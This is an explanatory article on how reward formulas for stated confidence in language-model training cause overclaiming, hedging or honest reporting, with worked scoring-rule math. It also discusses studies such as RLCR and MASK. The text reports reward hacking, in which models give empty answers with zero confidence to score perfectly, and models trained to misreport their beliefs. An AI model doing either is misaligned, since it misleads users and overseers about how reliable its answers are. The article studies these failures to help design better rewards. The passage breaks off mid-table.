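# How improper rewards for stated uncertainty teach trained agents to misreport beliefs

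## Beliefs, reports and proper scoring rules

A language model can express uncertainty about a question by giving a probability or a range of values, or by declining to answer. Developers can train it to do this by having it answer many questions, scoring each answer together with the stated confidence, and adjusting the model towards responses that scored well. The score is the reward, and its formula determines whether the model learns to report its actual uncertainty or to misreport it.

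Suppose a model's information makes its answer 70% likely to be right. The model could report "70%" or "100%". One plausible reward is 1 minus the gap between the stated confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Another is 1 minus the square of that gap.

| Reward | Report | If right | If wrong | Average when 70% of answers are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
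| 1 minus the gap | "70%" | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.58 |
| 1 minus the gap | "100%" | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.70 |
| 1 minus the squared gap | "70%" | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.79 |
| 1 minus the squared gap | "100%" | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.70 |

Suppose an agent believes an event is 70% likely, and its reward falls with the gap between its stated probability and the outcome. It scores higher on average by claiming certainty than by stating 70%. If the reward falls with the square of the gap instead, stating 70% scores higher. Both formulas look fair because they give higher rewards to statements closer to the outcome, so a developer could easily pick the wrong one.

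Some vocabulary makes the difference precise. The model's *belief*, $p$, is the probability that its information supports, as far as anyone can infer this from its behaviour or internal state (the word implies nothing about consciousness). Its *stated confidence*, $q$, is the number it reports. A *scoring rule* is a function that assigns a number to a stated probability once the outcome is in. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, write a confidence reward as a pair of functions, $f$ for right answers and $g$ for wrong ones. The *expected reward* of a report is then

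$$p\,f(q) + (1-p)\,g(q),$$

which is what the report earns on average over many questions where the model has that belief. The $q$ that makes it largest is the *best-paying report*.

A reward is *proper* if, for every belief $p$, reporting $q = p$ earns at least as much on average as any other report. It is *strictly proper* if, for every belief, $q = p$ earns more on average than every other report, and *improper* if, for some belief, another report earns more. Because the definition of proper covers every belief, the plain-gap reward is improper even though honest reporting earns the most when the model is entirely certain. A reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, whatever the stated confidence, has expected reward $p$ for all $q$. It is proper but not strictly proper, because every report earns the same on average.

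### The Brier and logarithmic scores

The squared gap in the table is the *Brier score*, $(q-a)^2$, where $a$ is 1 or 0 for a right or wrong answer. Lower is better, so as a reward it takes a minus sign. Its expected value shows why it favours honesty:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\mathbb{E}\,(q-a)^2 &= p\,(1-q)^2 + (1-p)\,q^2 \\
&= q^2 - 2pq + p \\
&= (q-p)^2 + p(1-p).
\end{aligned}
$$

The last term, the uncertainty in the question itself, does not contain $q$, so the model controls only $(q-p)^2$. That term is zero at $q = p$ and positive everywhere else, so the score is strictly proper. A report that is off by 0.3 worsens the score by 0.09 on average, while one that is off by 0.1 worsens it by only 0.01, so the incentive to be exact is weak close to the honest report.

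The *logarithmic score* is $-\ln q$ for a right answer and $-\ln(1-q)$ for a wrong one, and lower values are again better. Its expected value has slope $-p/q + (1-p)/(1-q)$, which is negative below $q = p$, zero there and positive above, so this score is also strictly proper. It penalizes extreme overconfidence more heavily than the Brier score does. For a belief of 0.7, reporting 0.99 instead of 0.7 raises the average Brier score from 0.21 to 0.29, but the average logarithmic score from 0.61 to 1.39. Reporting exactly 1 makes the expected logarithmic score infinite, because the score for a wrong answer is then infinite.

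The quadratic score comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, complained that forecasters were "playing the system" by studying the scoring formula instead of the weather, and looked for a scheme that "should influence the forecaster in no undesirable way". His original version adds the squared gaps for "rain" and "no rain", so it runs from 0 to 2, twice the modern scale. According to Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, McCarthy first stated the general idea of properness clearly in 1956, and Savage made such scores a foundation for the theory of subjective probability in 1971. Gneiting and Raftery (2005) gave the general characterisation in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, which appeared in a journal in 2007.

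For two outcomes, their theorem can be shown on a graph. Each possible report gives a straight line when its expected reward is plotted against the belief. The reward is proper when every line touches the same bowl-shaped curve from below, at the point where belief and report agree. Any bowl-shaped curve yields a proper reward in this way, so there are infinitely many proper rewards. The negated Brier score comes from the curve $-p(1-p)$.

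Gneiting and Raftery maximise scores, while most newer work minimises them, so the sign convention differs between papers. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that multiplying a score by a positive constant, or adding a term that depends only on the outcome, does not change the best report. But this assumes that the forecaster cannot influence the outcome, as is true of someone predicting rain. A language model chooses the answer whose correctness it then rates, so a bonus for right answers can change which answer it gives, even though the bonus depends only on the outcome.

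### Wrong beliefs and wrong reports

A proper reward encourages an agent to report what it believes, but that belief may be wrong. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives the example of a football referee who honestly states a falsehood by passing on a linesman's mistaken offside call.

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, built a test that measures honesty separately from accuracy. They ask a model about a fact several times in neutral terms to establish what it believes, and record "no belief" if the answers disagree. They also ask in a setting that gives the model a motive to state something false. They measure accuracy by comparing the belief with the truth, and honesty by comparing the statement with the belief. Across 27 models available by early 2025, accuracy tended to rise with the computing power used in training (a rank correlation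 of 0.87), while honesty tended to fall (−0.60). A benchmark that measures only accuracy would have missed the fall in honesty.

Their definition of lying includes an intent to make the listener believe the false statement, whereas a misreport of confidence requires only a gap between $q$ and $p$. That gap is also harder to measure than a false yes or no, because distinguishing a belief of 0.7 from one of 0.8 takes more precision than detecting a belief that something is true. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) notes that researchers can sometimes determine from a model's internals what it assesses to be true, and that where they cannot, honesty has no operational definition.

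Suppose two models both say "90%" on a set of questions and both get 70% of them right. One has poor judgement, and everything in its behaviour and internal state indicates 90% confidence. The other correctly judges that it has a 70% chance of being right, but training has taught it to say 90%. Because their records are identical, the answers and outcomes alone can't show which model needs better judgement and which needs a better reward.

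Only the second model is *overclaiming*, which means stating more certainty than the belief supports. A model overclaims by giving a probability too close to 0 or 1, or an interval that is too narrow. *Hedging* is stating less certainty than the belief supports, through a middling probability, an interval that is too wide or a needless abstention. (Older forecasting papers, Brier's among them, use "hedging" for any forecast that departs from what the forecaster thinks, in either direction.)

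### Calibration, and what it leaves out

What outsiders can check directly is *calibration*, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Of the answers to which a calibrated model gives 70%, about 70% are right. The usual summary is the *expected calibration error* (ECE). An evaluator sorts the reports into bins by stated confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

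$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}(B_m) - \text{confidence}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

Here $B_m$ is the set of reports in bin $m$ and $N$ is the total number of reports. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri et al., 2025) uses ten bins. If a model states 90% confidence in 60 answers and gets 42 right, and states 50% confidence in 40 answers and gets 20 right, the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.2 in the first bin and 0 in the second. The first bin holds 60% of the answers, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12.

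For intervals, the corresponding quantity is *coverage*, the share that contain the true value. Intervals that a model labels "90%" should have about 90% coverage.

Real forecasters fail these checks. In a series of 85 rain forecasts that Brier tabulated, it rained on only half of the occasions to which the forecasters had given a probability of 80% or more. (The table cannot show whether they believed their numbers.)

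Forecasts can pass the calibration checks without being informative. Brier also worked through ten forecasts from a period in which it rained on three of the ten occasions. A forecaster who said "30%" every time would have had perfect calibration and an ECE of zero, but would not have distinguished the rainy occasions from the dry ones. That constant forecast scores 0.42 on Brier's original scale, while the actual forecasts, which varied, scored a better 0.19. Ten cases are only an illustration, but they show that the Brier score also reflects how well forecasts distinguish between occasions, which calibration does not measure.

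Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, made the same point with a simulation of 10,000 forecasts. One simulated forecaster knew the current state of the weather and issued the ideal forecast. Another, the "climatological" forecaster, ignored the current state and always issued the long-run distribution. The standard calibration check, which looks at where each outcome falls within the forecast distribution, did not distinguish them. Coverage did not distinguish them either, because 90% intervals from both forecasters contain the truth 90% of the time, although the climatological ones are about 1.4 times as wide. The climatological forecaster lacks *sharpness*, meaning concentrated forecasts. The paper proposes that forecasters should maximize sharpness while staying calibrated. Strictly proper scores reward both, and for intervals,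 the interval score penalizes width as well as misses.

### How training turns a reward into a habit

The forecasters in the classical theory know the scoring formula and deliberately maximise their expected score. A trained model need not do either. In *reinforcement learning*, the model produces outputs, a program or a person scores them, and an update to the model's parameters makes some outputs more likely and others less likely. OpenAI's *Vanilla Policy Gradient*, a page of teaching material on one basic algorithm, describes the key idea as raising the probability of actions that lead to higher return (total reward) and lowering the probability of the rest. The aim is to produce outputs that score highly on average, as *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) explains for language models.

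Suppose that, on the questions the model gets right 70% of the time, it at first says "70%" on half and "100%" on the other half, regardless of whether the answer is right. With the plain-gap reward, "100%" averages 0.70 and "70%" averages 0.58, compared with an overall mean of 0.64, so the updates tend to make "100%" more common. Further rounds continue this shift until the model says "100%" on nearly all such questions. The model doesn't have to know the formula, want reward or intend to deceive anyone for this overclaiming to develop.

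The squared-gap reward instead favours the honest report of "70%", but only on average. When the answer is right, which happens seven times in ten, "100%" still earns more than "70%" (1.00 against 0.91). The honest report has the higher average because it earns 0.51 when the answer is wrong, while "100%" earns nothing. A small batch of questions that happens to go well can therefore push a model towards overclaiming, even under a strictly proper reward. Training pushes a model towards the report with the highest average reward, but a given model may stop short of it.

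A reward that ignores stated confidence gives a model no incentive to state one confidence level over another. Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. They then asked the trained model for its confidence. It was right 63.0% of the time, with an ECE and an average Brier score of 0.37 each. A model that said "100%" every time would get the same figures, since 1 − 0.63 = 0.37. Its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. On six other sets of questions, accuracy was 53.9% and both measures were 0.46, which fits the same pattern.

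Not all of this is due to training. The untrained model was already badly overconfident, with an ECE of 0.53 on the training task. Training improved the ECE on that task, as one would expect when a model keeps claiming near-certainty but gives more right answers. On the other six sets, the ECE worsened from 0.40 to 0.46. The model was never rewarded specifically for saying "100%", but the reward gave it no reason to say anything else.

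However, the same reward is improper for a model that reports its confidence through the probabilities with which it picks from a list of options. Suppose there are two options and the first is right 70% of the time. A model that matches its belief by picking them with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3 gets an average reward of 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, while one that always picks the first gets 0.70. These are the same numbers as for the plain gap, and reporting certainty again maximizes the average reward. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) therefore predicts that models trained this way will be overconfident.

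*SanSi* (2026) proposes repairing the reward by subtracting the probability that the model gave to the option it picked. A confident error then receives a lower reward than a hesitant one, and a right answer that the model thought unlikely receives a higher reward than one it was sure of. On average, the updates follow the gradient of half the Brier score, summed over the options. In each of three training runs, this reward produced a lower expected calibration error (ECE) than ordinary supervised training (about 0.076 on average, compared with 0.093), and the two methods' accuracies differed by at most one percentage point.

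## Finding the report that a confidence reward pays for

A developer can work out by hand, before any training, whether a reward needs a repair like the one in *SanSi*. If the reward for reporting confidence $q$ is $f(q)$ when the answer is right and $g(q)$ when it is wrong, an agent with belief $p$ expects a reward of $p f(q) + (1-p) g(q)$. The developer finds the $q$ that maximises this expected reward and compares it with $p$. The reward favours overclaiming if that $q$ is nearer to 0 or 1 than $p$ is, and hedging if it is nearer to one half.

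### Absolute error

The plain-gap reward from the previous section, $1 - |q - a|$, pays $q$ for a right answer and $1 - q$ for a wrong one, so the expected reward is

$$p\,q + (1-p)(1-q) = (1-p) + (2p-1)\,q.$$

The expected reward is a straight line in $q$, so it is highest at one end. For a belief of 0.7, the line is $0.3 + 0.4q$, which gives the 0.58 and 0.70 in the earlier table. For any belief below one half, the line slopes down and the best report is 0. The agent therefore maximizes its expected reward by rounding its belief to 0 or 1, except at exactly one half, where the line is flat and every report does equally well.

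The same reward can also be described as the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. *Linear Functions to the Extended Reals* (2021) uses it as the example of a scoring rule that is not proper, although this description sounds even more reasonable than absolute error.

For a belief $p$ above one half, reporting 100% earns $(1-p)(2p-1)$ more expected reward than reporting $p$ honestly. This gain peaks at 0.125 when the belief is 0.75 and falls to 0.045 at 0.95, so the incentive to misreport is strongest for moderately confident answers. Suppose a model's beliefs are accurate and spread evenly between 0 and 1, and it always rounds them to 0% or 100%. Its "100%" answers are then right 75% of the time and its "0%" answers 25% of the time, which gives an expected calibration error of 0.25. A reader also can't tell an answer the model believes at 55% from one it believes at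 95%, since it reports both as 100%.

Solving for the best report can be awkward when $f$ and $g$ are complicated, but there is a shortcut for checking whether it is honest. For the honest report to be best, the expected reward must be level at $q = p$, which means $p\,f'(p) + (1-p)\,g'(p) = 0$. Rearranging, and writing $q$ for $p$, gives

$$\frac{f'(q)}{1-q} = -\frac{g'(q)}{q}.$$

Tan and colleagues build a theorem on this condition. Suppose the two sides are equal at every confidence level $q$, and let $H(q)$ be their common value. The slope of the expected reward is then $H(q)\,(p - q)$. If $H$ is positive, the expected reward rises until the report $q$ reaches the belief $p$ and falls afterwards, so the reward is strictly proper. For the Brier score, both sides equal 2. For absolute error, they are $1/(1-q)$ and $1/q$, which are equal only at $q = 1/2$.

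All of this assumes an agent that maximises its average reward. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) notes that the quadratic score is not proper for a risk-averse agent. For example, suppose an agent has a belief of 0.7 and values each reward at its square root. If the reward is 1 minus the squared gap between report and outcome, its best report is about 0.65, because moving towards 0.5 reduces the difference between its rewards for being right and wrong.

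### Raising the error to a power

Absolute error and squared error belong to one family, in which the penalty is $|q - a|^k$. The average penalty is $p(1-q)^k + (1-p)q^k$. For $k$ above 1 this curve has a single lowest point, where the pull from the right answers balances the pull from the wrong ones:

$$p\,(1-q)^{k-1} = (1-p)\,q^{k-1}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{q}{1-q} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/(k-1)}.$$

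The fraction $p/(1-p)$ is the *odds* of being right, which is 4 to 1 for a belief of 0.8. With $k = 1.5$ the exponent is 2, so the best report for that belief has odds of 16 to 1, or a stated probability of 0.94. With $k = 3$ the exponent is one half, so the best report for the same belief has odds of 2 to 1, or 0.67.

| Belief | Best report, $k = 1$ | $k = 1.5$ | $k = 2$ | $k = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
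| 0.30 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 0.60 | 1 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| 0.80 | 1 | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 0.95 | 1 | 0.997 | 0.95 | 0.81 |

Honest reporting is the best strategy only when $k = 2$. If a developer cubes the error to punish confident mistakes more severely, the agent learns to hedge, because large misses dominate the average and a middling report avoids them. With a power below 2, small misses matter relatively more, so the agent scores better with an extreme report that is almost exactly right most of the time and badly wrong occasionally.

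These distortions are milder than the one from absolute error in two ways. They keep the order of the beliefs, so someone who knew $k$ could in principle convert the reports back, whereas rounding destroys the information. The gain from misreporting is also smaller. At a belief of 0.8, the best report beats the honest one by 0.12 under absolute error but by only about 0.02 for $k = 1.5$ or $k = 3$. Powers below 1 make the gain larger than under absolute error. If the penalty is the square root of the gap, a model with a belief of 0.7 gets an average penalty of 0.63 for reporting honestly and 0.30 for claiming certainty. Under absolute error the corresponding penalties are 0.42 and 0.30.

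### Flat and lopsided rewards

A reward for correctness alone doesn't depend on the confidence an agent states. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) notes that nothing in the training objective therefore discourages high confidence in a wrong answer. Factors other than the reward then determine stated confidence, which can drift up or down.

In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) found that training can shift stated confidence in either direction. They compared a small Qwen model prompted to use tools with versions that reinforcement learning had made better at using them, without any reward for confidence. They then averaged the stated confidence on questions that every version got wrong. With a search tool, the average rose from 0.90 to 0.95 on one set of questions and from 0.91 to 0.97 on another. With a code interpreter, it fell from 0.92 to 0.87 on problems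 from the 2024 AIME (a US mathematics competition). Xuan and colleagues suggest that faulty code returns error messages, while a search nearly always returns something, which the model mistakes for support. In both cases, the trained models were still very sure of their wrong answers. When Tan and colleagues compared several proper rewards, training on correctness alone also left models the most overconfident.

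Some rewards do respond to confidence, but with a bonus for confident right answers that the penalty for confident wrong ones fails to balance. Yuan, Nian and colleagues (2026), in *SEVA*, train a model to judge whether a source document supports a claim. One term of their reward adds $0.15q$ if the judgement is right and subtracts $0.10q$ if it is wrong. The expected value is

$$q\,\bigl(0.15\,p - 0.10\,(1-p)\bigr) = q\,(0.25\,p - 0.10),$$

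which increases with $q$ whenever the belief exceeds 0.4. The model chooses between two labels, so if it picks the likelier one its belief is at least 0.5. Full confidence is therefore the best-paying report on every claim.

Yuan and colleagues explain the unequal weights by saying that in safety-critical use a confident error does more harm than a confident right answer does good. That would justify weighting the penalty more heavily than the reward, but they weight it less. Swapping the weights would only move the switch from 0.4 to 0.6, and equal weights would put it at 0.5, as with absolute error. No choice of weights would make this term reward honest reports, because the expected reward is always a straight line in the stated confidence.

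The incentive is small, however. For a belief of 0.7, reporting 1 instead of 0.7 gains about 0.02, in a total reward that can reach 1.28. Two sample outputs from the trained model state 0.85 and 0.92, so it had not learnt to report 1 every time. The main results cover label accuracy and the quality of the supporting evidence, and do not show whether training made the model overclaim.

Lopsided weights distort the squared error too, though less drastically. Xuan and colleagues propose a reward whose confidence part is $-\beta_1(1-q)^2$ for a right answer and $-\beta_2 q^2$ for a wrong one, leaving out terms that do not depend on $q$. Setting the slope of its average to zero gives

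$$\frac{q}{1-q} = \frac{\beta_1}{\beta_2}\cdot\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The report that maximizes expected reward matches the agent's belief only when $\beta_1 = \beta_2$. If $\beta_1$ is twice $\beta_2$, an agent with a belief of 0.7 does best by reporting 0.82. If $\beta_1$ is half of $\beta_2$, it does best by reporting 0.54. The formula requires only that both weights be positive, so someone tuning them separately for accuracy could introduce a bias without noticing.

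### Confidence thresholds

Other rewards check only whether the stated confidence clears a threshold. Suppose a developer gives a reward of 1 when the model is right and states at least 80%, or is wrong and states less than 80%, and gives 0 otherwise. If the model believes it is right with probability $p$, its expected reward is $p$ for stating 80% or more and $1 - p$ for stating less. The high report is better whenever $p$ exceeds one half, so a model that is 60% sure does best by stating 80% or more. Moving the 80% threshold would change what the model has to state, but the cutoff of one half depends only on the reward amounts.

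A reward can match the model's report to its belief at a threshold $t$ by giving $1 - t$ for a right answer with confidence above $t$, $-t$ for a wrong one, and zero for any report below $t$. At $t = 0.8$, a report above the threshold gains 0.2 if the answer is right and loses 0.8 if it is wrong. If the model believes its answer is right with probability $p$, its expected reward for reporting above the threshold is $p(1-t) - (1-p)t = p - t$, which is positive exactly when $p > t$. This reward is proper but not strictly proper, since at $t = 0.8$ reports of 81% and 99% get the same reward.

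Averaging over many thresholds removes that slack. If $t$ is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, a report of $q$ clears every threshold below $q$. A right answer then earns $q - q^2/2$ on average and a wrong one $-q^2/2$, so the expected reward is $pq - q^2/2$. Its slope in $q$ is $p - q$, so the unique best report is the belief $p$. Raising the report a little is like accepting one more bet, which is favourable only if the belief is higher than the report.

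*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives a training reward in this way, and Tan and colleagues prove a similar result. The thresholds need not be equally likely, as long as every part of the range has some weight. This weight is the $H(q)$ in the slope condition. Equal weights give the Brier score, apart from its scale and a bonus for right answers. The logarithmic score corresponds to weights of $1/(q(1-q))$, which grow without limit near 0 and 1, so it penalizes false certainty heavily.

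### Absolute error against a group's accuracy

So far the report has faced a single outcome, right or wrong. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, use absolute error against a smoother target. In their main experiments they train Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems, sample eight answers to each problem, and have the model state a confidence after each one. They score the solution and the confidence separately, and each score adjusts only its own part of the text. The confidence reward is

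$$-\,|q - T|, \qquad T = \lambda\,\bar a + (1-\lambda)\,a,$$

where $\bar a$ is the share of the eight answers that are right, $a$ is 1 or 0 for the answer in question, and $\lambda$ is 0.5 in the main experiments. (They also penalise badly formatted output.)

Tan and colleagues point out that this reward is not proper. The paper's own theorem, that the best confidence equals the chance of being right, assumes a strictly proper score, which absolute error is not. An appendix gives the average slope of the absolute error for a single outcome as $1 - 2p$. This slope does not depend on the report, so the push towards 0 or 1 does not weaken as the report passes the belief.

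When the target is the group's accuracy instead of a single outcome, it can take many values. Raising the report slightly increases the error if the target is below the report and reduces it if the target is above. The average error is therefore smallest when the report is the target's *median*, the point it is equally likely to fall above or below. A single outcome has a median of 0 or 1, which is why the best report for it is rounded.

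Suppose an agent draws four samples, each with an 80% chance of being right, and its stated confidence is scored only against the fraction that are right. All four are right 41% of the time, exactly three are right another 41%, and two or fewer are right the remaining 18%. The median is three out of four, so the best report is 0.75. Its average absolute error is 0.155, compared with 0.164 for an honest 0.80 and 0.200 for claiming certainty. Misreporting therefore gains 0.009, compared with 0.12 when there is only one outcome. For any number of samples $n$, the median number of right answers is within one of the expected number, so the best report is off by less than $1/n$.

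The reward Ma and colleagues use lies between the two cases. Half of the target is still the single outcome, so the target is above one half whenever the answer is right and below one half whenever it is wrong. With eight samples, the best reports are as follows.

| Chance that each answer is right | Single outcome ($\lambda = 0$) | Mixture ($\lambda = 0.5$) | Group accuracy ($\lambda = 1$) |
|---|---|---|---|
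| 0.6 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.94 | 0.88 |

The mixture still rewards overclaiming, by 0.15 at a belief of 0.6 and by less at higher beliefs, but it no longer rewards reporting certainty.

These figures assume that the eight attempts succeed or fail independently, which is reasonable for a model that makes occasional errors in a long calculation. But if a model gives the same answer every time and is 80% sure of it, all eight samples are right or wrong together, so the group's accuracy is either 0 or 1 and the best report is again certainty. Smoothing therefore helps least on questions that a model answers consistently but may get wrong.

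Squaring the gap to the same target would remove the distortion in both situations. Expected squared error is lowest when the model reports the target's average instead of its median, and that average is $p$ for any number of samples and any $\lambda$, provided each attempt has the same chance of success. If the model gives one attempt a lower chance of success than the others, a group target is misleading even with squared error. Suppose the model solves a problem 80% of the time but gives this answer only a 20% chance. The average of the mixed target is 0.46, because the other seven attempts raise it.

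Ma and colleagues still report good calibration with their improper reward. Averaged over five mathematics benchmarks, the expected calibration error (ECE) of the stated confidence was 0.435 before training, 0.372 after training on correctness alone and 0.128 after training with their reward. In their replication of the proper reward from Damani and colleagues, which includes a Brier term, the ECE was 0.139. Accuracy was also higher with the improper reward than with the proper one, at 60.8% compared with 56.5%.

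The mixing weight had an effect that does not follow from the median argument. The ECE was 0.138 for the single outcome and 0.209 for the group's accuracy. If only the size of the distortion mattered, the single outcome should have given the worst calibration and the group's accuracy the best.

The single-outcome result may be good because the model, having worked through a problem, is often nearly sure whether it succeeded, so rounding its confidence to 0% or 100% changes little. A model that only ever said "0%" or "100%", and whose verdicts were right 86% of the time, would have an ECE of about 0.14. The weak group result came mainly from hard problems. With the group's accuracy as the target, the ECE was 0.038 on MATH-500, where the model solved about nine problems in ten, but 0.433 on the 2025 AIME, where it solved three in ten and was far too confident. Perhaps what it had learnt about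 its success rate on the training problems did not carry over to harder ones.

The advantage over the proper reward can't be credited to absolute error, because the two methods also differ in whether they score the solution and the confidence separately. When Ma and colleagues removed that separation from their own method, its ECE doubled to 0.258. None of their ablations replaces only the absolute gap with the squared one, so they don't show how much harm the improper formula does.

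## Rewarding the answer and the confidence together

Ma and colleagues' method scores the solution and the confidence separately. If a single reward covers the whole response instead, the model can also raise its confidence score by changing its answer. Suppose the model has a 70% chance of solving a problem, and its only reward is the negated Brier score. If it tries to solve the problem and honestly states 70%, its average reward is −0.21. If it writes "unknown" and states 0%, its reward is 0, the maximum, because the answer is certain to be wrong and the stated confidence is therefore exactly right.

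The Brier score is still strictly proper here, since the honest report is the best one for each of the two answers. But properness only concerns reports about the same answer, so an answer that is sure to fail can still get a higher reward than one that might succeed. Tan and colleagues call the result *confidence reward hacking*, where the model answers wrongly or not at all, with low confidence.

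This happens readily in practice. Damani and colleagues took a model they had already trained to answer correctly and continued its training with the Brier score as the only reward. The model then gave empty or trivial answers with confidence 0, so its accuracy was 0% while its Brier score and ECE were both a perfect 0.00. Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on four sets of questions with either the Brier or the logarithmic score alone. Its accuracy was at most 0.03% at every level of difficulty.

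One way to avoid this problem is to let the confidence score adjust only the text that discusses and states the confidence. When Damani and colleagues did this, accuracy stayed at 62.0% and the ECE was 0.08. But the stated confidence was of little use for judging individual answers. A randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one only 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

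### Adding a bonus for being right

The main proposal of Damani and colleagues keeps a single reward but adds a point for a right answer. They call it *reinforcement learning with calibration rewards* (RLCR). With $a$ equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$a - (q-a)^2.$$

A right answer earns $1-(1-q)^2$ and a wrong one $-q^2$. In the example above, trying with a stated confidence of 70% now earns 0.91 seven times in ten and −0.49 otherwise, or 0.49 on average. Writing "unknown" with confidence 0 still earns 0, so the agent does better by trying.

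Their theorem about this reward has two parts:

- For any given answer, the best-paying report is the answer's actual chance of being right.
- Among answers with honestly stated confidence, the one most likely to be right earns the most.

The first part holds because a bonus that depends only on the outcome doesn't change the best report. For the second, the average penalty for an honest report is $p(1-p)$, as shown in the earlier derivation of the Brier score. The *honest payoff*, the average reward for trying and reporting honestly, is therefore $p - p(1-p) = p^2$, which rises with $p$.

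The proof also covers other scores. Write $S(q,1)$ for the penalty when the answer is right, $S(q,0)$ for the penalty when it is wrong, and $k$ for the weight on the penalty. (In the previous section $k$ was a power; here it is a multiplier.) As $p$ rises, the honest report rises with it, but at the best report a small change in $q$ makes no difference to the average. The slope of the honest payoff is then simply the gap between the rewards for being right and being wrong:

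$$1 - k\,\bigl[S(p,1) - S(p,0)\bigr].$$

For the squared error, the bracket is $(1-p)^2 - p^2 = 1 - 2p$, which never exceeds 1, so with $k = 1$ the slope is never negative. For the logarithmic score, the bracket is $\ln\frac{1-p}{p}$, which is 4.6 at a belief of 1% and grows without limit as the belief approaches zero. So for any positive weight, a better chance of being right lowers the payoff from honest reporting when the belief is low enough.

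Damani and colleagues summarise this as a requirement that the score be bounded. That rule of thumb is slightly too generous, because the size of the bound also matters. Twice the squared error is bounded, but a one-point bonus is still too small for it.

### What RLCR achieved

In one set of runs, Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions from HotpotQA, the dataset used for the correctness-only results given earlier. Each question comes with two relevant paragraphs mixed in with irrelevant ones. The researchers removed none, one or both of the relevant paragraphs, each for a third of the questions, so that many questions could not be answered from the text. In another set of runs, they used 15,000 mathematics problems with numerical answers. The model wrote its reasoning and answer, then an analysis of what might be wrong, and then its confidence.

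| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy, correctness only | Accuracy, RLCR | ECE, correctness only | ECE, RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | HotpotQA | 63.0% | 62.1% | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| HotpotQA | six other sets | 53.9% | 56.2% | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Mathematics | three mathematics sets | 72.9% | 72.7% | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| Mathematics | five other sets | 52.5% | 50.9% | 0.49 | 0.25 |

Calibration improved a great deal on the kind of question the model was trained on, with almost no loss of accuracy. For example, when a test question asked who won an oceanography prize in 2018, both models named the wrong person, but the model trained on correctness alone gave its answer with 100% confidence and the RLCR model with 25%.

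On other kinds of question, the calibration errors remained large and included both overconfidence and underconfidence. On SimpleQA, which consists of obscure factual questions, the HotpotQA-trained RLCR model was right 12% of the time and had an ECE of 0.34. On CommonsenseQA, it was right 91% of the time and had an ECE of 0.30. Confidence can't exceed 100%, so overconfidence can account for at most 0.09 of the CommonsenseQA figure, and the model must mostly have been underconfident. By the same reasoning, it must mostly have been overconfident on SimpleQA. Its stated confidence differed far less between the two sets than its accuracy did.

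(The model trained on correctness alone had an ECE of only 0.09 on CommonsenseQA. Damani and colleagues treat this as an accident: that model claims near-certainty everywhere, and on this set it happened to be nearly always right.)

The theorem doesn't cover such transfer. It describes which behavior is rewarded on the questions that the developer scores, and a model can learn honest confidence on those without learning to judge its chances elsewhere. If only one answer to a question can be right, a model's confidences in the different answers should add up to no more than 1. The RLCR model's totals clustered around 1 on HotpotQA but often exceeded 1 on unfamiliar datasets, which is another sign that what it learned did not fully transfer.

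The gain came mostly from the reward, not from asking the model to analyze its uncertainty. Having the correctness-only model write such an analysis lowered its ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. When Damani and colleagues told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its ECE rose from 0.03 to 0.09, still far below either figure. The gain varied by model. Compared with training on correctness alone, RLCR cut the ECE on HotpotQA from 0.38 to 0.09 for OLMo-2-7B, but only from 0.36 to 0.23 for Qwen3-8B.

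### How heavy the confidence term can be

RLCR weights correctness and squared error equally. A developer who cares a lot about calibration might well double the weight on the error. With weight $k$, a scheme that Tan and colleagues call Brier-$k$, a right answer earns $1 - k(1-q)^2$ and a wrong one $-kq^2$. Honest reporting then earns

$$
\begin{aligned}
p\,\bigl[1 - k(1-p)^2\bigr] - (1-p)\,k\,p^2 &= p - k\,p(1-p)\,\bigl[(1-p) + p\bigr] \\
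&= p - k\,p(1-p).
\end{aligned}
$$

At $k = 1$ this is $p^2$, as before. At $k = 2$ it is $p(2p-1)$, which is negative for any belief between 0 and one half. A wrong answer with confidence 0 earns 0 for any $k$, so under Brier-2 the model does better to give such an answer whenever it has less than an even chance of being right. In general, the break-even belief is $1 - 1/k$.

The same calculation for the logarithmic score with weight 1 (Log-1) gives an honest payoff of $p + p\ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p)$, which crosses zero at a belief of about 0.65.

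| Chance of being right | Correctness only | Brier-1 (RLCR) | Brier-2 | Log-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.01 | −0.08 | −0.23 |
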